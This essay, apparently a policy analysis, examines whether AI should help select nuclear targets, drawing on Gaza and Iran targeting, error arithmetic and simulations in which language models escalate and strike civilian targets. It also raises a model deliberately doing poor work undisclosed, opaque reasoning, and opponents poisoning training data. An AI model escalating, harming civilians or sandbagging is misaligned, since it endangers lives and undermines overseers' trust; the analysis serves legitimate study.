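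Lavender's use in Gaza is a poorer match for nuclear targeting because the system searched for individuals among a large population, while nuclear planners mostly target installations and forces. But the threshold for counting someone as a militant has a nuclear equivalent. Planners could set a minimum probability for treating a building as a missile store, and lowering it would lengthen the target list without anyone deciding to add any particular building.

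### Comparing them with adaptive nuclear targeting

Changing nuclear targets during a war would look much more like the targeting work in Iran. The conventional record supports treating such changes more cautiously than peacetime planning, but only weakly, because no public study compares error rates with and without AI under wartime pressure. Experiments on automation bias can fill part of that gap.

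The Chinese ship is the most useful case because the correction came so late. Officials could still recall the aircraft and keep the boarding team off the ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, the team would have opened the hold and probably found the mistake within hours. Officials who discovered a similar error after firing a ballistic missile could not call it back.

Conventional forces can also learn from the results of their strikes. They can photograph a site afterward, compare it with the target file and correct the software or the database before the next attack. Over thousands of strikes, these checks can reveal a pattern of errors. Forces don't always make them, however. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the Israeli army stopped routinely checking the results of strikes on junior militants whom Lavender had marked.

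No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no recent results to learn from. Engineers could still test some parts of a nuclear targeting system. For example, the military could hide its own missile launchers to get some idea of how well the software finds them. But no exercise can reproduce how a government would respond to a nuclear attack. In a real war, the military might not discover a targeting error until it had destroyed the wrong place, and by then the opponent could already have fired back.

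A good record in conventional war would therefore be only limited evidence that software is safe for nuclear targeting. Failures there would be more informative, because a program that does badly with frequent feedback is unlikely to do better with almost none.

Conventional and nuclear targeting can also overlap. The New Republic argues that the AI used in Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal, and it points to "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. A military could use Maven to find those missiles and attack them with conventional weapons, and Kimball's proposed ban would not apply. The country under attack would still be losing nuclear forces that AI had helped to target, and it might decide to use the rest while it could.

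## How models and the people checking them make mistakes

Suppose software proposes 200 targets for a nuclear plan and ten of them (5 percent) should not be on the list. If reviewers catch half of these errors, five wrong targets stay in the plan. The numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends on both how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers notice. The table keeps the number of errors at ten and varies the share that reviewers catch.

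| Errors caught | Wrong targets left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 2 | 89% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch each error and that catching one doesn't change their chance of catching another. Reviewers who caught 90 percent of errors would be doing very well, but they would still have about a two-in-three chance of leaving at least one wrong target in the plan.

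A second team that also caught half of the errors would cut the remaining five to 2.5, provided it noticed different things from the first team. But if five of the original ten errors don't show in the target files because the files rely on an old photograph, at least five errors would remain no matter how many teams read the files.

No public source appears to report how often AI makes mistakes in nuclear targeting, or how often the people checking it catch them. The technical arguments for excluding AI are reasons to think its error rate is hard to measure or higher than it looks, and the arguments about people are reasons to expect that they would catch few of its mistakes.

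### No nuclear war to learn from

Software has no real cases from which to learn whether an opponent that has lost half its missiles will fire the rest. It has to learn from exercises, simulations and books, so it learns whatever assumptions they contain.

Language models in the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) treated small nuclear strikes as a manageable step. Payne thinks one reason may be that their training data includes Cold War writing that presents small nuclear weapons as usable, but he could not test this explanation.

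Better simulations would help only up to a point. Shanahan argues that no current model can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers wargames crucial but insufficient.

Human planners have never experienced a nuclear war either, so the missing data doesn't show whether they or software would choose targets better. That is a problem for anyone who wants to introduce the software, because nobody can show that it would be an improvement. The missing data matters much more for revising targets after nuclear use than for keeping a peacetime list of fixed sites up to date.

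### What the experiments tested

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they test language models in invented crises. Rivera and colleagues started much of this work in 2024 by having models run imaginary countries, and most of the models escalated. Later experiments have been larger, but in nearly all of them the models decide how far a country should escalate, not which targets it should strike.

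*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models choose targets, but only for conventional strikes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulated air conflicts, controlling all six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

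Llama struck at least one civilian target in 67 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 17 percent. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. A simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so if Llama used them all, it chose a civilian target less than 2 percent of the time. That rate is low for a single choice, but a nuclear plan contains many choices, and deliberately attacking a hospital is a more basic error than misreading a photograph. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on, with the expected number of civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

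Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the actions on their list were strikes. A real planning system would be very unlikely to offer a refugee camp as a target, and no people played the same game for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that general-purpose models do not reliably follow the most basic rule of targeting on their own, but we can't use it to predict how often purpose-built military software would break that rule.

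In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they decided how far to escalate, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. A model chose it in one of them, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which random accidents built into the simulation raised to all-out war.

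In the largest of these experiments, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but every model recommended using them in under 2 percent.

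Two studies used smaller designs that tested a single decision. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini 640 short scenarios, 100 times each, asked whether to launch a military intervention, and repeated the test on four other models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate.

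| Experiment | Decision | Models | Did it test target choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | Actions in an air conflict | 3 | Yes, for conventional strikes |
| Payne | How far to escalate | 3 | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons | 8 | No |
| Chupilkin | Whether to intervene | 5 | No |
| Touchent | Whether to launch | 9 | No |

Results depend heavily on the design of the test, and looking at only one could give a badly wrong idea of how GPT-5.2 behaves. In Touchent's game, it launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the scenario and the language. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 almost never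 recommended nuclear use.

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released later generations of models than any tested in these experiments. Newer models may do better or worse, and a military would probably adapt whichever one it bought. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for judging a planning system, but the tested models' sensitivity to wording and deadlines is a good reason to test any new system under many conditions.

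### Confident answers that change

A language model can write a fluent recommendation even without good grounds for it, and its answer may change when someone repeats the question. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would see a plausible rationale and no sign that another run might give a different answer.

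A good record can also be misleading. The models in Payne's study mostly forecast their opponents' moves fairly well, which made their worst failures harder to anticipate. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was winning with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noted in its written reasoning that its opponent's bluffing might hide a real strike, but its forecast still underestimated what the opponent did next.

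In September 2025, Shanahan warned mainly about "false confidence" in the information that shapes leaders' view of a crisis. He noted that leaders may not know AI helped produce that information, because the software may belong to an intelligence system or a conventional weapon outside the nuclear command system. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would at least help people see which assessments to check, though it would not correct a false one.

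Planners could deal with some of the instability by running a model many times and showing how much the answers vary. This is worth doing, but consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs giving the same answer 72 percent of the time, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Corrupted data

An opponent who knows that software helps choose targets can try to mislead it. The simplest way is to change what the sensors detect, for example by building decoys that the software labels as missile launchers. A harder way is to tamper with the training data so that the software overlooks a certain kind of site. The tampering could go unnoticed for years, because the software would do well on every test that did not include such a site.

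Shanahan warns that errors from manipulated data could spread through connected systems if people don't supervise them closely enough. He also expects opponents to use faked recordings of leaders and tailored disinformation to distort the signs analysts watch for. He presents these as risks, not as things that have happened to a nuclear system.

Deception works on people too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. Software that compares several kinds of data might be harder to fool than an analyst with one photograph. But an opponent who obtains a copy of the software, or something similar, can keep adjusting a decoy until it works, which nobody can do with a particular analyst. Keeping the software secret would protect it for a time but would also make outside testing harder.

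### Reasoning that reviewers cannot inspect

Chupilkin changed one fact at a time to measure how each affected the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4o mini gave for willingness to intervene. Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Each of the drawbacks lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths lowered it least. A user could not have learned the size of these effects from a single answer.

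A program that ranks targets could have similar hidden weights, and a new version could change them. GPT-4o mini gave an average score of about 35, while the larger GPT-4o, from the same company, averaged about 2.

Chupilkin's method partly addresses the problem, since testers can learn a lot about a program without looking inside it. His seven yes-or-no factors made 128 combinations for each type of conflict, and 20 would make over a million. Testers could sample them, but they might miss the combination that comes up in a war.

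In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning was related to its decision whether to launch, but it did not reveal that the language of the reasoning could change that decision. The model was advising a country that was already winning. In the ordinary English test, it launched in 8 percent of the runs in which its reasoning used moral terms and 65 percent of the others. When Touchent gave it the same English prompt with an added instruction to reason in either English or Japanese, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 37 percent of the Japanese ones. Each condition had only 30 runs.

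A model could also deliberately do poor work without disclosing it. None of these experiments tested for that, and such work on a target list might look like ordinary error.

Doctors can use some drugs without knowing exactly how they work because trials have shown what the drugs do to patients. The most important nuclear judgments have no equivalent trials. Defenders of the software can say that people don't fully understand their own reasoning either, but without such trials they have a weaker case that results matter more than explanations.

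### How people respond to a machine's advice

Experiments on automation bias mostly use simple tasks, but they measure whether people resist bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

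People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so many of these changes were improvements. The figures measure how readily people defer, which is only part of automation bias.

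Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds and the public in 9.0 percent, but the totals behind these percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

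These results are more encouraging than the usual warnings about automation bias. If reviewers let wrong targets through only as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, fewer than one of the ten errors would remain. But this calculation leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The cadets could also check the easier pictures against a guide, and they were better than the public at the task before any AI was involved. Their training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test that.

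Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing a machine-made target list usually sees the machine's answer first, so automation bias could well be stronger there. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission either, such as failing to notice a target that the software never listed.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of all rounds. That would be roughly nine in ten of the rounds where the advice was correct, so the figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer. It is therefore only weak evidence that people distrust AI too much.

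Other studies differ on how readily people defer to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their judgments when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a machine could give moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may defer to machines without reporting or even noticing it. They may also be more skeptical of machines on moral questions than on identifying objects. If so, reviewers might question a target's value while accepting the software's identification of it.

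Better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the wrong targets on the list of 200 from ten to four, and reviewers then relax and catch only 10 percent of the errors instead of half. On average, 3.6 errors would remain instead of five. The upgrade would still help, but much less than expected from its test results.

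### Too little time to review

Skilled reviewers can still run out of time. Suppose ten of them have one hour for the 200 targets, and a proper check of one target takes 15 minutes. Together they can check 40. If a proper check catches 90 percent of errors and the other 160 targets get no real check, about eight of the ten errors will remain. With five hours, they could check every target and leave one error on average.

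*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* makes a similar argument about fighter pilots who supervise armed drones. If a drone's software quickly produced a list of targets, the pilot might not notice that it had wrongly tagged an airliner as a threat. The argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. One officer's reported 20-second checks in Gaza are closer to real evidence.

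Shanahan fears that in a crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the recommendations, so he wants the military to study the question beforehand. Software could also put the targets it rates least certain at the top of the reviewers' list. This would help if those were the targets most likely to be wrong. But an incorrect target rated highly certain would go to the bottom, where a hurried reviewer might never reach it.

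In peacetime the staff can take the five hours, so this objection applies mainly to adaptive targeting. Time pressure can also arise without AI. A person could hand reviewers 200 new targets an hour before a deadline, although people working without software would struggle to produce so many.

### Options that never reach the menu

A reviewer can reject a bad option but may not notice that a better one is missing. Jensen and colleagues came across this problem in their own test. They reran a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked the models for an alternative. On the escalation questions, the models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers.

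On arms control, the listed options were only to cooperate or not. The models proposed an alternative in 14 of 24 cases, and all 14 alternatives were to cooperate with conditions. The original results do not show this preference. Two of the researchers compared all 40 alternatives, including those from the other subjects, with the original lists. For 28 of them, at least one researcher judged the alternative close to the model's usual answer, so the lists had often left out a condition or a combination rather than an entirely new idea.

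In that experiment, models chose from a list of options that people had written. A president choosing from a list generated by a machine would be in the same position, but with far less time and probably no "None of the above" option.

Payne's models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. None of the models chose any of them in 21 games, even when losing. If a similar model drafted a president's options, it might include several sizes of attack and no concessions. This is an inference, since Payne's models did not draft their own options.

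Human planners also leave out options. Nixon waited years for planners to give him options for small nuclear strikes. Software might have drafted them in an afternoon. But a longer list of options gives the president no more choice if software also shortens it before the president sees it.

### Would people alone do better?

An exclusion would remove the software's errors and bring back whatever errors people make without it. The number that remains depends on three things:

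wrong targets left = number of targets × error rate × share of errors missed

In the first example, the software chooses the wrong target 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch half of the errors, so 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 errors remain. Suppose that planners working alone choose the wrong target 8 percent of the time, but their colleagues catch 70 percent of the errors because they are more willing to question a person. Then 200 × 0.08 × 0.3 = 4.8 errors remain, slightly fewer than with the software, even though the planners made more mistakes initially. If the planners' error rate were 12 percent, 7.2 errors would remain and the software would be the better choice. But if the software led the staff to propose 400 targets instead of 200, ten of its errors would remain.

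In real accidents, people have both trusted automated systems too much and wrongly rejected their output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had also favored the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

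People also defer to other people. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often after a human analyst's advice as after an AI's, and they paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been trained and tested than to whether it was a human or an AI. Excluding AI would not guarantee independent review, because a junior officer may be just as reluctant to challenge a respected colleague's target file as an AI's.

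Very few studies directly compare people and models in this area. Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a 2024 wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options. The experiments by Payne, Drinkall and Jensen and colleagues had no human players, so they can't show that people would have chosen better.

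A useful comparison would start with cases in which the right answer is known, such as old sites whose purpose later became clear or launchers that the military had hidden itself. Researchers would add a known number of false targets and randomly assign planning teams to work without AI, start from its list, or see its list only after making their own. Every team would have the same evidence and deadline. The researchers would count the wrong targets approved and the real ones missed, and estimate the expected civilian harm. They would then repeat the trial with a much shorter deadline, because the results could easily differ between peacetime planning and adaptive targeting.

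The trial would need each group to review about 1,850 targets to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a fall from five wrong targets in 200 (2.5 percent) to half that rate. It would need more if the same mistake affected many targets. Each group's share is roughly nine lists of 200, which a planning staff could work through in its regular exercises.

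## What AI-assisted targeting could gain, and how rivals might respond

Keeping AI out of nuclear target selection would also mean giving up any good it could do there. Most people who defend its use think it could help a president order a less destructive attack, or help planners foresee how an enemy would react. They don't want software to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

### Changing an option in a few minutes

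A president warned of a nuclear attack has a few minutes and a short list of prepared options. Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of under secretary of state for arms control in 2020, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that critics should compare AI with those conditions rather than ideal ones. He writes that a president might want to spare some targets or add others, but the staff would have almost no time to work out the consequences. Software might revise an option on request and estimate its military effect and the harm to civilians.

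Ford accepts that a president using such a tool might still make a worse choice than one with experienced advisers and several days to think. But no president will have several days during an attack warning. Ford also admits that little is public about the real menu of strike options, so his view of its limits is partly an impression.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an option has 40 aimpoints and would kill an estimated 600,000 civilians. The president asks what would happen if the attack left out everything within 20 kilometers of a city. The software removes six aimpoints, and the estimate falls to 150,000 deaths. This would clearly help a president who could otherwise only accept or reject the whole option. The president would still make the moral judgment, and the software would apply it.

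But planners could prepare much of this in peacetime. If they sorted the 40 aimpoints into ten groups, and the president could keep or drop each group, the option would have 1,024 versions. An ordinary program could calculate the effects of every version, and the staff could check the groups and a sample of the totals. Dropping a target isn't always simple, because sparing an air defense base could make it harder for bombers to reach other targets. But adding one is much harder, since it needs an aimpoint, a weapon, a place in the schedule and a legal review. Newer AI would therefore help most with additions, where a mistake could also destroy a place that nobody had meant to attack.

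Ford's critics worry that such tools would narrow a president's choices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford University researcher Herbert Lin (2025) imagines an automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader would still make the decision, but would have no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Lin doubts that the leader could tell whether it was reliable.

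The present menu is narrow too, and a president already depends on other people's work when choosing from it. But officials have had time to review the prepared options, while nobody will have reviewed an option that software produced two minutes ago. So a president would be trading a few reviewed options for many unreviewed ones. That could be a good trade if the president starts from a reviewed option and uses the software to ask questions about it. It looks much worse if the software produces only one recommendation and the president has little time to decide.

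Hruby and Miller (2021) agree with Ford on this point. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear risks, they judged AI decision support relatively low in risk and probably stabilizing, though they wanted more research first. They wrote before militaries were using large language models widely. No published experiment appears to have tested whether leaders make better nuclear choices with such a tool than with a printed menu.

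### Would easier limited options make nuclear use more likely?

As with adaptive planning in general, a tool that makes small attacks easier to design could save or cost lives, depending on whether the president would otherwise order a large attack or none. Some made-up numbers show why the chance of escalation matters too. Suppose that in a certain crisis, a president with only large options has a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons, and that any large attack leads to all-out nuclear war. With a small option available, the chance of nuclear use rises to 6 percent. The risk of all-out war is then the same in both cases if one in three small attacks leads to it:

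0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02

The small option reduces the risk if fewer than one in three escalate, and increases it if more do. There is no direct evidence of the real share. AI would also change less than the example suggests, because the American plan has included small options for years. AI would mainly produce more of them, faster and better suited to the crisis.

Speed poses a particular danger during an attack warning. A president who isn't sure the warning is real might hesitate to order a huge attack but be willing to order a small one, which would start a war if the warning were false.

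An estimate of civilian deaths might also lead a president to spare a city if it is high, or make an attack seem acceptable if it is low. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, who studies AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers very accurate missiles with small warheads. He thinks they could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he warns that countries have been willing to start wars that kill tens of thousands. A program that underestimated the deaths would make an attack seem even more acceptable, and a president would have no quick way of noticing the error.

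### Applying Lin's criteria

Lin thinks some uses of AI in nuclear planning are riskier than others, and he lists six conditions that make a use less risky. He gives selecting targets before a conflict as an example of a use that allows enough time for human review, and contrasts it with selecting targets in real time. He does not assess either use against all six conditions, so the judgments in the table are based on his list but are not his own.

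| Condition | Peacetime war plans | Adaptive nuclear targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes would do little harm | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Partly, such as image analysis and scheduling | Partly, but not during a nuclear attack |
| People have time to review the output | Usually | Often not |
| People can check the output against known facts | For locations, but not for a target's importance | Less often, since reports may be late or wrong |
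| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, if the staff keep their skills | Doubtful if staff or computers have been lost |
| People can limit the harm if it fails | Yes, by correcting the list before any attack | Only until a missile launches |

Peacetime planning does much better, mainly because people can find and correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. Lin warns against adding the conditions up into a score, since they measure different things. That warning matters here because both uses fail the first condition badly, and a planner could meet the other five and still leave a school on the target list.

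Some peacetime planning tasks also meet these conditions better than others. Lin thinks AI is better suited to optimization, where people can measure the result, than to recommending courses of action. He thinks it is particularly poorly suited to judging an opponent's intentions. By that standard, software that matches weapons to targets whose values people have already set is easier to defend than software that determines which targets an enemy's leaders care about most.

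The peacetime advantages may not last. Minab showed that planners may not use the extra time to check old records. If software lets a command cut its planning staff, the remaining planners may gradually lose the ability to plan without it. Planners could also keep using the peacetime software in a war, when Lin's conditions would be a reason not to use it.

### Keeping pace with rivals

Strategic Command's leaders defend AI partly on the grounds that rivals will use it. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Correll expects the first country to fully harness AI responsibly to gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He was referring to AI across sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control. His predecessor, General Cotton, argued in 2024 that superior AI improves deterrence by helping the United States combine its conventional and nuclear forces,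 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

This is a strong argument for military AI in general but a weaker one for using AI to choose nuclear targets. A country deters a nuclear attack mainly by being able to strike back. For that, it needs weapons that survive, communications that work, and a list of targets that would still be worth destroying. Many of those targets don't move, and planners can choose them years in advance. If China used AI to select its nuclear targets, the United States wouldn't lose its ability to retaliate just because its planners worked more slowly.

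Falling behind would matter more if a rival used AI to find American submarines or jam American communications. But the answer to those threats is to hide the submarines better and protect the communications, and an exclusion limited to target selection would allow both. Falling behind would also matter more if the United States wanted to destroy a rival's missiles before they could be fired, because that does depend on speed.

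The Pentagon doesn't seem to regard AI in nuclear operations as urgent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that it is "taking a back seat" to AI's use in intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. They add that some nuclear-related work continues, for example on NC3 cybersecurity. This low priority suggests, but doesn't prove, that the military would lose little today under an exclusion.

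### Predicting a rival's reaction

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, proposes a different use for AI in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026). He wants the Pentagon to build models of how Chinese leaders make decisions. Planners would describe a possible American attack, and the models would estimate how China might respond.

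His example is a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model might give these chances:

- 68 percent that China attacks bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
- 20 percent that it does nothing
- 10 percent that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2 percent that it attacks Hawaii with a nuclear weapon

Peters also imagines that China has used nuclear weapons first and the president has ordered a nuclear reply that won't widen the war. The commander would give the model several attack options, and it would estimate which was most likely to end the conflict and which to bring an all-out response.

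Someone has to predict how Chinese leaders would react, with or without AI. Human advisers may guess poorly, and a model's estimate would at least be clear enough for people to dispute. Peters concludes that if AI can predict these reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

It is hard to see how anyone could test whether a model can predict a rival's nuclear response. In the Hainan example, the model puts the chance of a nuclear response at 12 percent. If the United States never attacks the base, nobody learns whether that was right. If it attacks once and China responds with conventional weapons, the true chance could still have been 1 percent or 40 percent. Researchers could score the model's forecasts of smaller events, such as China's reactions to naval exercises. A model that failed at those would deserve little trust, but one that did well might still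 be wrong about nuclear war, where the situations are, as Peters himself says, "largely unprecedented".

Others who see benefits in AI doubt this particular use. Ford expects software to do badly for the foreseeable future at deterrence and controlling escalation, because these depend on leaders' fears, ambitions and moral judgments. Lin's doubts about judging intent support Ford's view, as do the failed forecasts in Payne's simulated crises.

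Peters accepts firm limits. He wants the model to be only one input for commanders and says AI should never determine courses of action or target sets. He also thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. His position is closer to Kimball's than the title of his article suggests. They would probably disagree about letting the model rank the commander's options. People would have chosen the targets in each option, but the ranking could determine which of those targets the United States attacked.

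### Automation after an all-out war has begun

Ford makes a much more radical argument about damage limitation. If deterrence has failed and an all-out nuclear war is under way, he argues, there is little left to signal or negotiate. The country's remaining job is to destroy the enemy's unfired weapons as quickly as possible, before they can hit cities. Software may be good at the mechanical work of finding and destroying them.

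He compares it to the automatic guns that defend a warship. A crew under missile attack on the open sea can switch the guns to automatic because people would react too slowly. He likewise sees "some logic in fully autonomous AI nuclear warfighting" once nuclear war is devastating the world. He recognizes that this would conflict with what Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, that people and not AI should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

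If Ford's assumptions hold, destroying even a few missiles before launch could save millions of people. This possible benefit is a direct argument against Kimball's clause on adaptive targeting, which would apply in this situation.

The assumptions are doubtful, though. A ship's gun shoots at something already flying toward the ship, usually with nobody else nearby. A nuclear weapon aimed at a missile launcher kills people who live near the launcher, which may turn out to be a decoy or to have fired already. Someone also has to decide that an all-out war has begun, when satellites may be blinded and reports may conflict. If that decision is wrong, automated strikes could turn a limited nuclear war into an all-out one.

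Even a very large nuclear war might end early if leaders on both sides could agree to stop. Software built only to destroy weapons quickly would not be designed to wait for such an agreement, and it might destroy the command center the other side would need to order a ceasefire. Hruby and Miller call automated retaliatory launch highly risky and say countries should avoid it. Ford's system differs a little from the one they discuss, which fires back after an attack, but it would require the same trust in machines when no one could check them.

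The case for automation would also weaken if the Pentagon's new guidance gave damage limitation a lower priority, because planners would need to hunt fewer launchers.

### Why a rival might fear a first strike

Ford limits his argument to a war that has already begun. A rival can't count on the United States to observe that limit, because the sensors and software that could find and retarget mobile missiles during a war could also do so an hour before one.

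Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, 50 survive. If better tracking and faster retargeting raise the attacker's chance to 90 percent, an average of 10 survive, and the country would need 500 launchers for 50 to survive.

The attacker still couldn't strike safely. If it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.003 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, that chance is only 37 percent. Better targeting can therefore frighten a rival long before a first strike becomes a reasonable choice.

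In *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, the military analyst Manuel Galileo expects a frightened country to build more weapons, deploy more kinds of them, disperse its forces or become readier to launch, and argues that none of these responses makes a crisis more stable. That seems too sweeping. A country that can hide its missiles well has less reason to fire them in a hurry, so routine dispersal could be calming. Dispersal is more dangerous when launchers leave their bases suddenly during a crisis, because the other side may take this as preparation for an attack.

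Launching on warning is the most dangerous response. A country that expects to lose 90 of its 100 launchers by waiting has a strong reason to fire them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, and the sensors could be wrong. Pimpale adds that a country falling behind in AI might try to sabotage its rival's training runs or corrupt the rival's data. In the extreme, it might bomb the rival's data centers, which could start a war.

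Excluding AI from target selection would give a rival only limited reassurance. Planners would take longer to match a weapon to a launcher that has moved, but the United States could still use AI to find the launcher.

### How well AI can track mobile missiles

Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack could hit them there with little need for tracking. AI would make a difference mainly in a crisis, after the launchers had moved onto roads and into shelters.

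Armed forces have found dispersed launchers very hard to hunt. American pilots had little success against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. Missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted by Hvylya, considers Israel's 2025 air campaign against Iran arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers in large numbers. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force.

The hunt for Iranian missile launchers in the 2026 war was much larger. In March, The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) described drones and satellites finding launchers that missiles then destroyed within minutes. Published estimates of how many launchers survived differ widely.

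| Date | Source of the estimate | Iranian launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | Israeli military | About one-third left |
| Early April 2026 | American intelligence | About half intact |
| Early April 2026 | Israeli military | 20 to 25 percent operational |

The first figure comes from The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which cited Bloomberg's finding that a week of intensive attacks had barely changed the number of launchers. The April figures come from CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues. They differ partly because Israel left out launchers trapped in caves and tunnels, while the American total may have included them. The Pentagon called CNN's report "completely wrong".

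The American defense secretary said in March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent. That can be true even if half the launchers survived, because a launcher hidden in a tunnel can't fire. Keeping launchers hidden may be enough in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war a launcher that comes out and fires once can destroy a city.

Conditions in Iran also favored the attackers, because the United States and Israel controlled the air and their drones could wait overhead. Even then, according to Britzky and colleagues' sources, Iran used tunnels to protect its launchers and often managed to fire and move them before anyone could hit them. The campaigns still show that a modern air force can destroy many mobile launchers. The United States used AI to help choose targets in the Iran war, but no public source separates AI's contribution from that of drones,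 satellites and spies.

China would be a much harder target. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses Wu Riqiang's 2020 model to estimate that none of China's missile silos would survive an American nuclear first strike today. If American surveillance keeps improving, the analysis estimates that at most 22 mobile launchers on high alert would survive a strike in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

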